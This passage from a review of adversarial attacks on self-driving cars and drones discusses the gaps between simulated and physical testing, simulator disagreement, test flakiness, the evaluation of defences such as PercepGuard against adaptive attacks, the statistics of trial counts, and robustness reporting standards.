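Nearly a third of the simulated failures were false alarms, where the physical car passed, but no lap that passed in simulation failed on the track. Stocco and colleagues conclude that researchers can reliably test attacks of this kind in simulation alone. However, only four laps passed in simulation, all with Chauffeur, which is little evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted. Chauffeur also produced eight of the ten false alarms, failing eight attack laps in simulation and none on the track, whereas DAVE-2 failed every lap in both.

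Stocco and colleagues suggest that attacks are less effective on real images because these are noisier and more varied than the simulator's clean images. The difference could also come from training. The team trained one copy of each model on simulated laps and another on physical laps, and one copy may have been more robust to the pattern than the other. Software added the pattern to the camera images, so the experiment left out printing, lighting and viewing angle, which are the main reasons to expect a physical attack to fail.

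Simulation was more useful for choosing physical tests than for replacing them. For this analysis, the team lists 86 configurations that passed in simulation (slightly fewer than the failure counts imply), of which 25 failed on the track. They proposed skipping the physical test when the model had been confident about its steering in simulation. This would have avoided 44 of the 86 tests and missed 4 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the missed failures as 5% because it divides them by all 86 tests, but they make up 16% of the failures on the track.

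### Full-size vehicles and simplified physics

We can learn little about attacks from some driving models that transfer successfully from simulation to a full-size vehicle. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, trained a driving model in CARLA without real-world data and ran it on a Ford E-Transit van. They distinguish the observation gap, the difference between simulation and reality in what the model receives from its sensors, from the dynamics gap, the difference in how the vehicle responds to the model's commands.

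In CARLA, the model receives a perfect overhead map of the road and its users. The physical van has to build this map from a front camera, using a network that labels each part of the image. Other software adapts the model's commands to the van. In a proof-of-concept test, the van followed another car, avoided obstacles and handled a stop sign.

A printed patch would not affect the model in CARLA, because the simulator supplies the map directly, but on the van it might mislead the network that builds the map. Good performance in ordinary driving therefore doesn't show that the results of an attack test in the simulator would transfer to the van, unless the simulator includes the van's camera processing.

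Simplified physics can also make a driving model look better than it is. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added random errors to a simulated car's acceleration and steering. Planners that had learned by imitating recorded drivers tended to drift without recovering, while one trained by reinforcement learning lost at most 8% of its score. Canevaro and colleagues argue that ordinary closed-loop scores are therefore an optimistic upper limit on real performance. They chose the errors as a stress test and didn't measure them on a real car, so the results show how sensitive the planners are to such errors, but not how much simulated and real performance differ. Such errors could strengthen or weaken an attack, because they can make it harder for a planner to recover but also change the angles from which the car's camera views an adversarial patch.

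Simulators built from recorded traffic can also miss collisions. If the simulated car leaves the path of the car that made the recording, it may enter an area that was hidden from the original sensors. If a pedestrian was standing there, the simulator has no record of them, and the simulated car can drive through that spot without registering a collision.

### Different simulators, different verdicts

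Different simulators can give conflicting results for the same test, so they can't all reproduce reality well. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping model on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

They then searched for roads that made lane-keeping systems fail. When they searched with one simulator, on average only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators. Searching with two simulators at once and favouring roads on which both agreed raised this to 70%. An older method, which searches in each simulator separately and combines the results afterwards, reached 65%.

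Results can also differ between industrial simulators, not just between those built on game engines. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated driver-assistance tests in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and Stocco and colleagues describe the agreement as low.

Combining simulators helps remove failures caused by a flaw in one of them, but it can't reveal a flaw that they all share. If every simulator omits lens glare, none will show the car missing a sign because of glare. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping model's failures better than either did alone. However, it checked those predictions against a digital twin of a small car, so this too was a comparison between simulators. None of these three studies tested an attack.

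### Random variation in one simulator

Repeating an unchanged test in the same simulator can also produce different results. Software engineers call such tests flaky. One cause is delay between the simulator and the driving software. An image that arrives slightly late can change when the car steers, which changes every later image.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on how it defined a failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky because of bugs, the rendering engine and other unintended effects. A flaky scenario may change its result only occasionally, so the share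 of CARLA verdicts that are wrong may be lower than a third.

According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually places in the scene, so two runs with identical settings could contain different traffic, and the difference would be hard to notice. The driving software may also act differently each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a system whose learned policy can produce different actions from the same instruction and starting position, and small differences then grow as the system reacts to its own movements.

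Random variation can look like a reality gap. Suppose a car fails a test 20% of the time both in simulation and on a track, so that the simulator is perfect in this respect. If a team runs the test once in each setting, the chance that the verdicts differ is:

$$2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Nearly a third of such comparisons would suggest a mismatch that doesn't exist. Stocco and colleagues drove only one lap per configuration in each setting, so some of the mismatches they found may not be real. More repetitions would help separate false mismatches from real ones, but they can't correct a simulator that always renders a sign too brightly.

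Results may vary much less between runs in simple scenes. Shen and colleagues recorded only one simulated drive for their comparison because they found that results generally varied little, and in their stop-sign tests all ten runs of each configuration ended with the same verdict. The car approached one sign on a straight road, where small timing differences have less room to grow than in dense traffic.

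### From simulated to real drone flights

There is less evidence for drones. *SensoDat* (2024), a paper on simulated driving data, notes that drone tests have behaved differently in simulation and in reality, and also between simulated runs. Stocco and colleagues mention work by Hildebrandt and Elbaum that mixes simulated and real sensor data on a flying drone. This brings simulation closer to real flight, but it isn't the same as finding a failure in simulation and then reproducing it in flight.

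The sound attack on a drone's camera mount made the tracker switch to the wrong person in 75% of simulated trials and 60% of flights. This comparison is rough because there were only ten flights, and the simulation used different trackers and a simulated camera mount. A proper check would use the same flight software, tracker and starting positions in both settings. It would also repeat in flight some of the trials the drone passed in simulation, because repeating only the failures would show which ones don't happen in flight but miss cases where the drone passes in simulation and fails in flight.

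### Why attacks are harder to simulate than ordinary driving

Ordinary test scenes don't look for a simulator's mistakes, but an optimiser can find them by accident. Let δ be an attack pattern, S its success rate and e the simulator's error for that pattern:

$$S_{\text{sim}}(\delta) = S_{\text{real}}(\delta) + e(\delta)$$

The optimiser chooses the pattern with the highest simulated success rate, so it tends to pick one whose success rate the simulator overestimates. Suppose there are 100 patterns, each of which would work in 50% of physical trials, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The errors roughly cancel out across all 100 patterns, but the highest simulated success rate will on average be about 75%, which is 25 points too high. A real optimiser compares far more than 100 patterns, and it can adjust a pattern step by step to exploit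 a flaw in the renderer.

A simulator can therefore be accurate for ordinary signs and still overestimate how well attacks designed inside it work. Attacks designed elsewhere, such as the published patterns in PASS, are less likely to be overestimated.

Attacks also tend to operate close to a threshold, so a small optical error can reverse an attack's result without changing the result of the ordinary test. Suppose a detector reports a sign when its confidence is above 0.3. In simulation, a clean sign scores 0.90, and a patch lowers this to 0.28. If the real camera's exposure raises both scores by 0.03, the detector still reports the clean sign but now reports the attacked one too.

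These effects explain why attacks often weaken outside the simulator, but simulation can also underestimate an attack. In the AdvScene comparison, rendering overestimated how well patches worked beyond 3 metres, whereas the mirror attack on LiDAR localization caused larger errors in physical tests than in simulation, though the two used different LiDARs. Researchers therefore can't correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated success rate.

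### What approval rules ask of simulation

Regulators accept some simulated evidence but expect manufacturers to show that the simulator is fit for the purpose. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, requires an assessment of the simulation tools' credibility, including validation against physical tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the UN's guidelines on its New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) also recommend comparing virtual and physical results, and justifying any use of the simulator under conditions the comparison didn't cover.

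On this principle, evidence that a simulator reproduces braking on a dry road doesn't show that it can reproduce a printed patch. To rely on simulated attacks, a manufacturer would have to physically test similar attacks at the distances and in the light it wanted to cover. The credibility rules don't set a standard test for this. Cybersecurity falls under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to assess and manage the risk of attacks on their vehicles but doesn't set a standard for how accurately a simulator must reproduce a patch or a laser.

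Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers but doesn't approve them, also combines simulated tests with physical checks. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that its procedure allows idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives correct information about the objects around it. Idealised perception is reasonable for testing braking and steering, but a test that uses it can't show whether an adversarial patch would fool the car.

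## Testing defences and repeating results

One working attack proves that a system has a weakness. A defence needs a different test, because it has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Let D(a) be the share of cases in which the defence stops attack a, A the set of attacks open to an attacker, and T the smaller set that researchers tested:

$$\min_{a \in A} D(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in T} D(a)$$

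A study measures a defence's lowest score across the attacks it tests, but the car's safety depends on the lowest score across all the attacks an adversary could use. Adding an attack to the tests can lower the measured minimum but never raise it, so a published score is an upper limit on the defence's worst-case performance.

A defence can perform much worse against one attack than another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences on pictures of pedestrians. With SAC, the patch-removing defence from *Segment and Complete*, average precision for people was 51.8 out of 100 under one published attack and 4.2 under another. The team then retrained SAC on a much broader set of patches that didn't include the second attack, and its score under that attack rose to 71.3. The same retraining raised the score of another defence,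 Adyolo, only from 18.3 to 22.4. Broader training can help against unfamiliar attacks, but it's hard to predict when.

### What to measure for each kind of defence

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) separates empirical defences, which researchers test by attacking them, from certified ones, which come with a mathematical guarantee. All nine driving defences that Shen and colleagues listed in 2022 were empirical. Six were consistency checks, and three made the model itself harder to fool.

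A consistency check compares a result with something that should agree with it. It might compare the objects in a LiDAR scan with those from a stereo camera, or check whether an object's movement over several frames fits its label. Researchers need to report the false-alarm rate along with the detection rate, because a check that always raised an alarm would detect every attack. Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one tracked object in 10,000 is under attack, and a check detects 99% of attacks but also raises an alarm for 5% of the other objects. It would raise about 500 false alarms for every real one. A car that braked hard at each of them would probably be more dangerous than one without the defence.

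Hardening a model generally makes it less accurate on ordinary images, as Gupta and Passerone note, so adversarial training needs to be tested on clean data as well as under attack. Filters that alter the image before it reaches the model can do more obvious harm. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several on openpilot's driving model, which estimates the distance to the car ahead. For cars within 20 metres, a filter that makes random changes to the image cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34.5 metres to 5.0. But a test with only nearby cars would have missed the harm the filter did between 60 and 80 metres. At that range, it turned an error of 8.5 metres under the same attack into one of 21.3 metres in the opposite direction, and it caused an error of 24.2 metres under plain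 random noise, which hardly affected the undefended model.

A certified defence guarantees that no attack within stated limits can change the result. The natural measure is the share of objects that the guarantee covers. Zheng and colleagues instead measured average precision under one published attack. On the YOLOv3 detector, two certified defences scored 68.5 and 69.2, against 87.4 for the best empirical defence. This comparison understates the value of certification, which is meant to limit the damage from the worst attack. But the guarantee holds only for a limited number and size of patches, and an attacker can exceed those limits. Shen and colleagues found no certified defence designed for driving. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) still list guarantees over a whole sequence of a robot's actions as an open problem.

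Any defence that runs while the car is driving also needs to be timed on the car's own computer. PAD, one of the stronger defences in Zheng and colleagues' tests, takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 400 metres. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that PoseGuard, a defence for cars that share sensor data, adds less than 5 milliseconds. But that figure comes from a server with a data-centre graphics processor, so the delay on a vehicle could be much longer. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) tested no defences, partly because the more demanding ones exceeded its platforms' computing and timing limits.

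### Attackers who know about the defence

In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that only three of eight papers on driving defences included any adaptive attack. All three reported that their defences withstood the attacks. One team ran existing attacks on its defence's own model. Another identified the physical assumption behind its defence and designed attacks to break that assumption. The second test is more convincing because it targets a possible weakness specific to that defence.

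More recent papers vary in how well they test defences. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) is a good example. Its defence moves the camera to gather more views, and the team attacked the perception model, the movement policy and the whole pipeline separately. They did this because attacking the whole pipeline at once can fail just because the optimisation is too complicated, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Some of the older defences in the comparison had filters that block the gradient calculation, so the team computed gradients as if those filters left the image unchanged.

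Zheng and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In their tests, adaptive attacks substantially bypassed most defences, and SAC failed easily, but PAD held up well. They attribute this partly to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes an adaptive attack hard to optimise. PAD may be robust, or a better optimiser might defeat it. It also did worse in tests with printed patches, where it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image, which would rule it out for use in a car.

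In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a consistency check in real driving and report that it withstood adaptive attacks. Sahu and colleagues ran their attack detector in closed loop in CARLA, but only against attackers who didn't know about it. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The tests of ARMOR, the drone controller, also lacked an adaptive attack. These individual examples can't show whether adaptive testing has become more common since 2022.

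### PercepGuard under fixed and adaptive attacks

Man, Muller and colleagues present PercepGuard in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It defends against attacks that make a detector mislabel an object, such as labelling a car as a person. A small network predicts the object's type from the shape and movement of the boxes around it over time. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

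The team simulated patches on recorded driving videos. The fixed attack tried only to change the label. The adaptive attack also tried to reshape the boxes to look like a person's. The last column gives the share of all attacked objects that the detector mislabelled without an alarm.

| Patch size in a 416×416 pixel image | Fixed attack detected | Adaptive attack detected | Adaptive attack fully successful |
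|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 pixels | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40×40 pixels | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60×60 pixels | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

With the largest patch, the detector mislabelled 87.6% of objects and PercepGuard missed 14.3% of those, so 12.6% of all objects were mislabelled without being detected. When the adaptive attack could change everything except the sky, PercepGuard detected only 42% of the mislabelled objects, although it had appeared nearly perfect against the fixed attack.

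Man and colleagues then gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. In CARLA, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch, or 72.7% if the attacker could also falsify both speeds. They credit the added speeds for the rise from 85.7% to 99.4%. But they also switched from real videos with five classes of object to simulated ones with three, so the speeds may not explain the whole improvement. The paper's headline result combines the 99% detection rate from CARLA with a 5% false-alarm rate from the real videos. The false-alarm rate in CARLA was 8%.

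The stated delay is also optimistic. PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about one second, enough time for a car at 30 mph to travel 13 metres. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more frames to recognise their movement.

PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks in physical tests that used a projector or a screen on the back of a vehicle. The screen limited the optimised patches to the smallest size in the table, and at that size the adaptive attack had almost always failed on recordings too. The physical tests therefore did little to challenge the defence.

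Xie and colleagues, who designed the FlyTrap umbrella, ran a harder test by applying PercepGuard's released model to their drone videos. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases with the umbrella's ordinary pattern but only 2.8% with one designed to evade it. Evading the alarm did not weaken the attack, as the average score for shrinking the tracker's box was 57.3% with the evasive pattern and 53.6% with the ordinary one.

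One defence checks whether a person's body parts and movements fit the detection. *VOGUES* reports a detection rate of 96.8% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%, and concludes that adaptive attacks need perturbations about 30 times stronger. When the defence was tested on a drone, the alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% when the pattern was adaptive. A plain, harmless umbrella set off the alarm more often than the adaptive pattern did, at 66.3%.

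Neither defence was built for a drone that follows one person, and the PercepGuard retest didn't include vehicle speeds, so these results are weak evidence of how either defence would perform in a car. They do show that a high detection rate is a poor guide to how a defence will perform when the task and the attacker change.

### How many runs are enough?

If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at one-sided 95% confidence:

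$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

In the sign tests on production cars, each combination that failed in all three runs could therefore have a true success rate of up to 63%. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre in ten flights, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, researchers need 299 runs with no successes, or 473 with one.

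The formula also applies to a defence that misses no attacks, but the result covers only the attack used in those runs. Even hundreds of runs with a fixed attack don't show how often an adaptive one would succeed. A success rate below 1% may also be too high if the attack is an object that stays by the road. If 100 cars pass a sign and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

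Video frames are a poor substitute for runs because neighbouring frames are so similar. If m is the number of frames in each video and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video, then N frames are worth about this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Three videos of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same video, are equivalent to about six independent frames (300 / 50.5). If the attack failed in all 300 frames, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate would be about 40%, rather than the 1% obtained by treating all the frames as independent.

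Testing whether a defence works takes more runs than people might expect. Suppose an attack succeeds in eight of ten runs without a defence and four of ten with it. Even if the defence did nothing, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 17% of the time. Simulated runs are easy enough to repeat hundreds of times, and they need to be repeated because their results can also vary at random.

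### Sharing code without sharing an attack

Other researchers can't easily repeat most of this work. In 2022, Shen and colleagues found released code for 7 of 34 papers from security conferences and for 1 of 12 on sensor attacks. They found it for over half of the papers from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. They think the main reason is that security papers use many kinds of attack hardware, which is harder to share than software.

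Researchers have good reasons to withhold some details of an attack. A manufacturer can update software quickly, but a vulnerable LiDAR may stay on the road for years. Publishing a finished adversarial pattern is especially risky because anyone with a printer can use it without knowing how to design one. Informing manufacturers before publication gives them time to respond but doesn't guarantee a fix.

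Secrecy also has drawbacks. The team that tested production cars had to rebuild some attacks from written descriptions, which made the failures harder to interpret. A skilled attacker can rebuild an attack the same way, so withholding details mainly stops less skilled ones. Openness can also put honest researchers at a disadvantage, because it makes their defences easier to test. Man and colleagues released PercepGuard's model, so Xie and colleagues could test it directly. For VOGUES, Xie's team had to train a replacement for a part its designers hadn't released, so the result against it is less certain.

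Shen and colleagues suggest publishing either detailed hardware designs or software that models what an attack can do. Software seems the better default. For example, a model of how many false points an attacker can add to a LiDAR scan lets others test a defence without building or aiming a laser. A few groups still have to check the model against physical measurements, and they need the hardware details. Publishing defence code carries less risk, and the PhySense team has put its code in a public archive.

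### What a robustness report should state

In February 2026, Gupta and Passerone proposed a common framework for testing the vision systems of connected vehicles. It covers accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked data; the attacker's access and limits; effects on driving; delay; energy use; and the number of trials. They haven't run a benchmark with it.

The framework includes white-box and black-box results but doesn't explicitly require an attacker who knows about the defence. An attacker can have full access to a detector without knowing about the check that protects it. The framework also doesn't list false alarms from a defence or control runs with a harmless object. The table adds these to the framework's main items.

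| Item | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| System | Model, training data, software version and sensors |
| Attacker | Knowledge of the model and of the defence, physical access, number of queries |
| Attack | Size or strength limits, distances, angles, light and random seeds |
| Controls | Results with no attack and with a harmless object of similar size and colour |
| Component result | Clean and attacked accuracy, with the definition of a success |
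| Driving result | Collisions, violations, emergency braking and human takeovers |
| Defence | Detection rate, false-alarm rate, and results under fixed and adaptive attacks |
| Cost | Delay and energy use on the vehicle's own computer |
| Evidence | Number of independent runs, confidence limits, and which code and data others can get |

Researchers who can't measure one of these should say so. Man and colleagues, for example, say that planning and control were outside the scope of their work, so readers know that a detection by PercepGuard isn't evidence that the car would have avoided a crash.

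Some attacks try to slow perception down instead of causing a wrong answer, for instance by flooding the detector with false objects. For these attacks, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends also reporting the resources the attacker needs, how much harm the attack does, and whether the system had any limit or monitor in place. Some of these attacks fail when the software caps the number of detections, so a delay measured without a cap may not occur in a car that has one.
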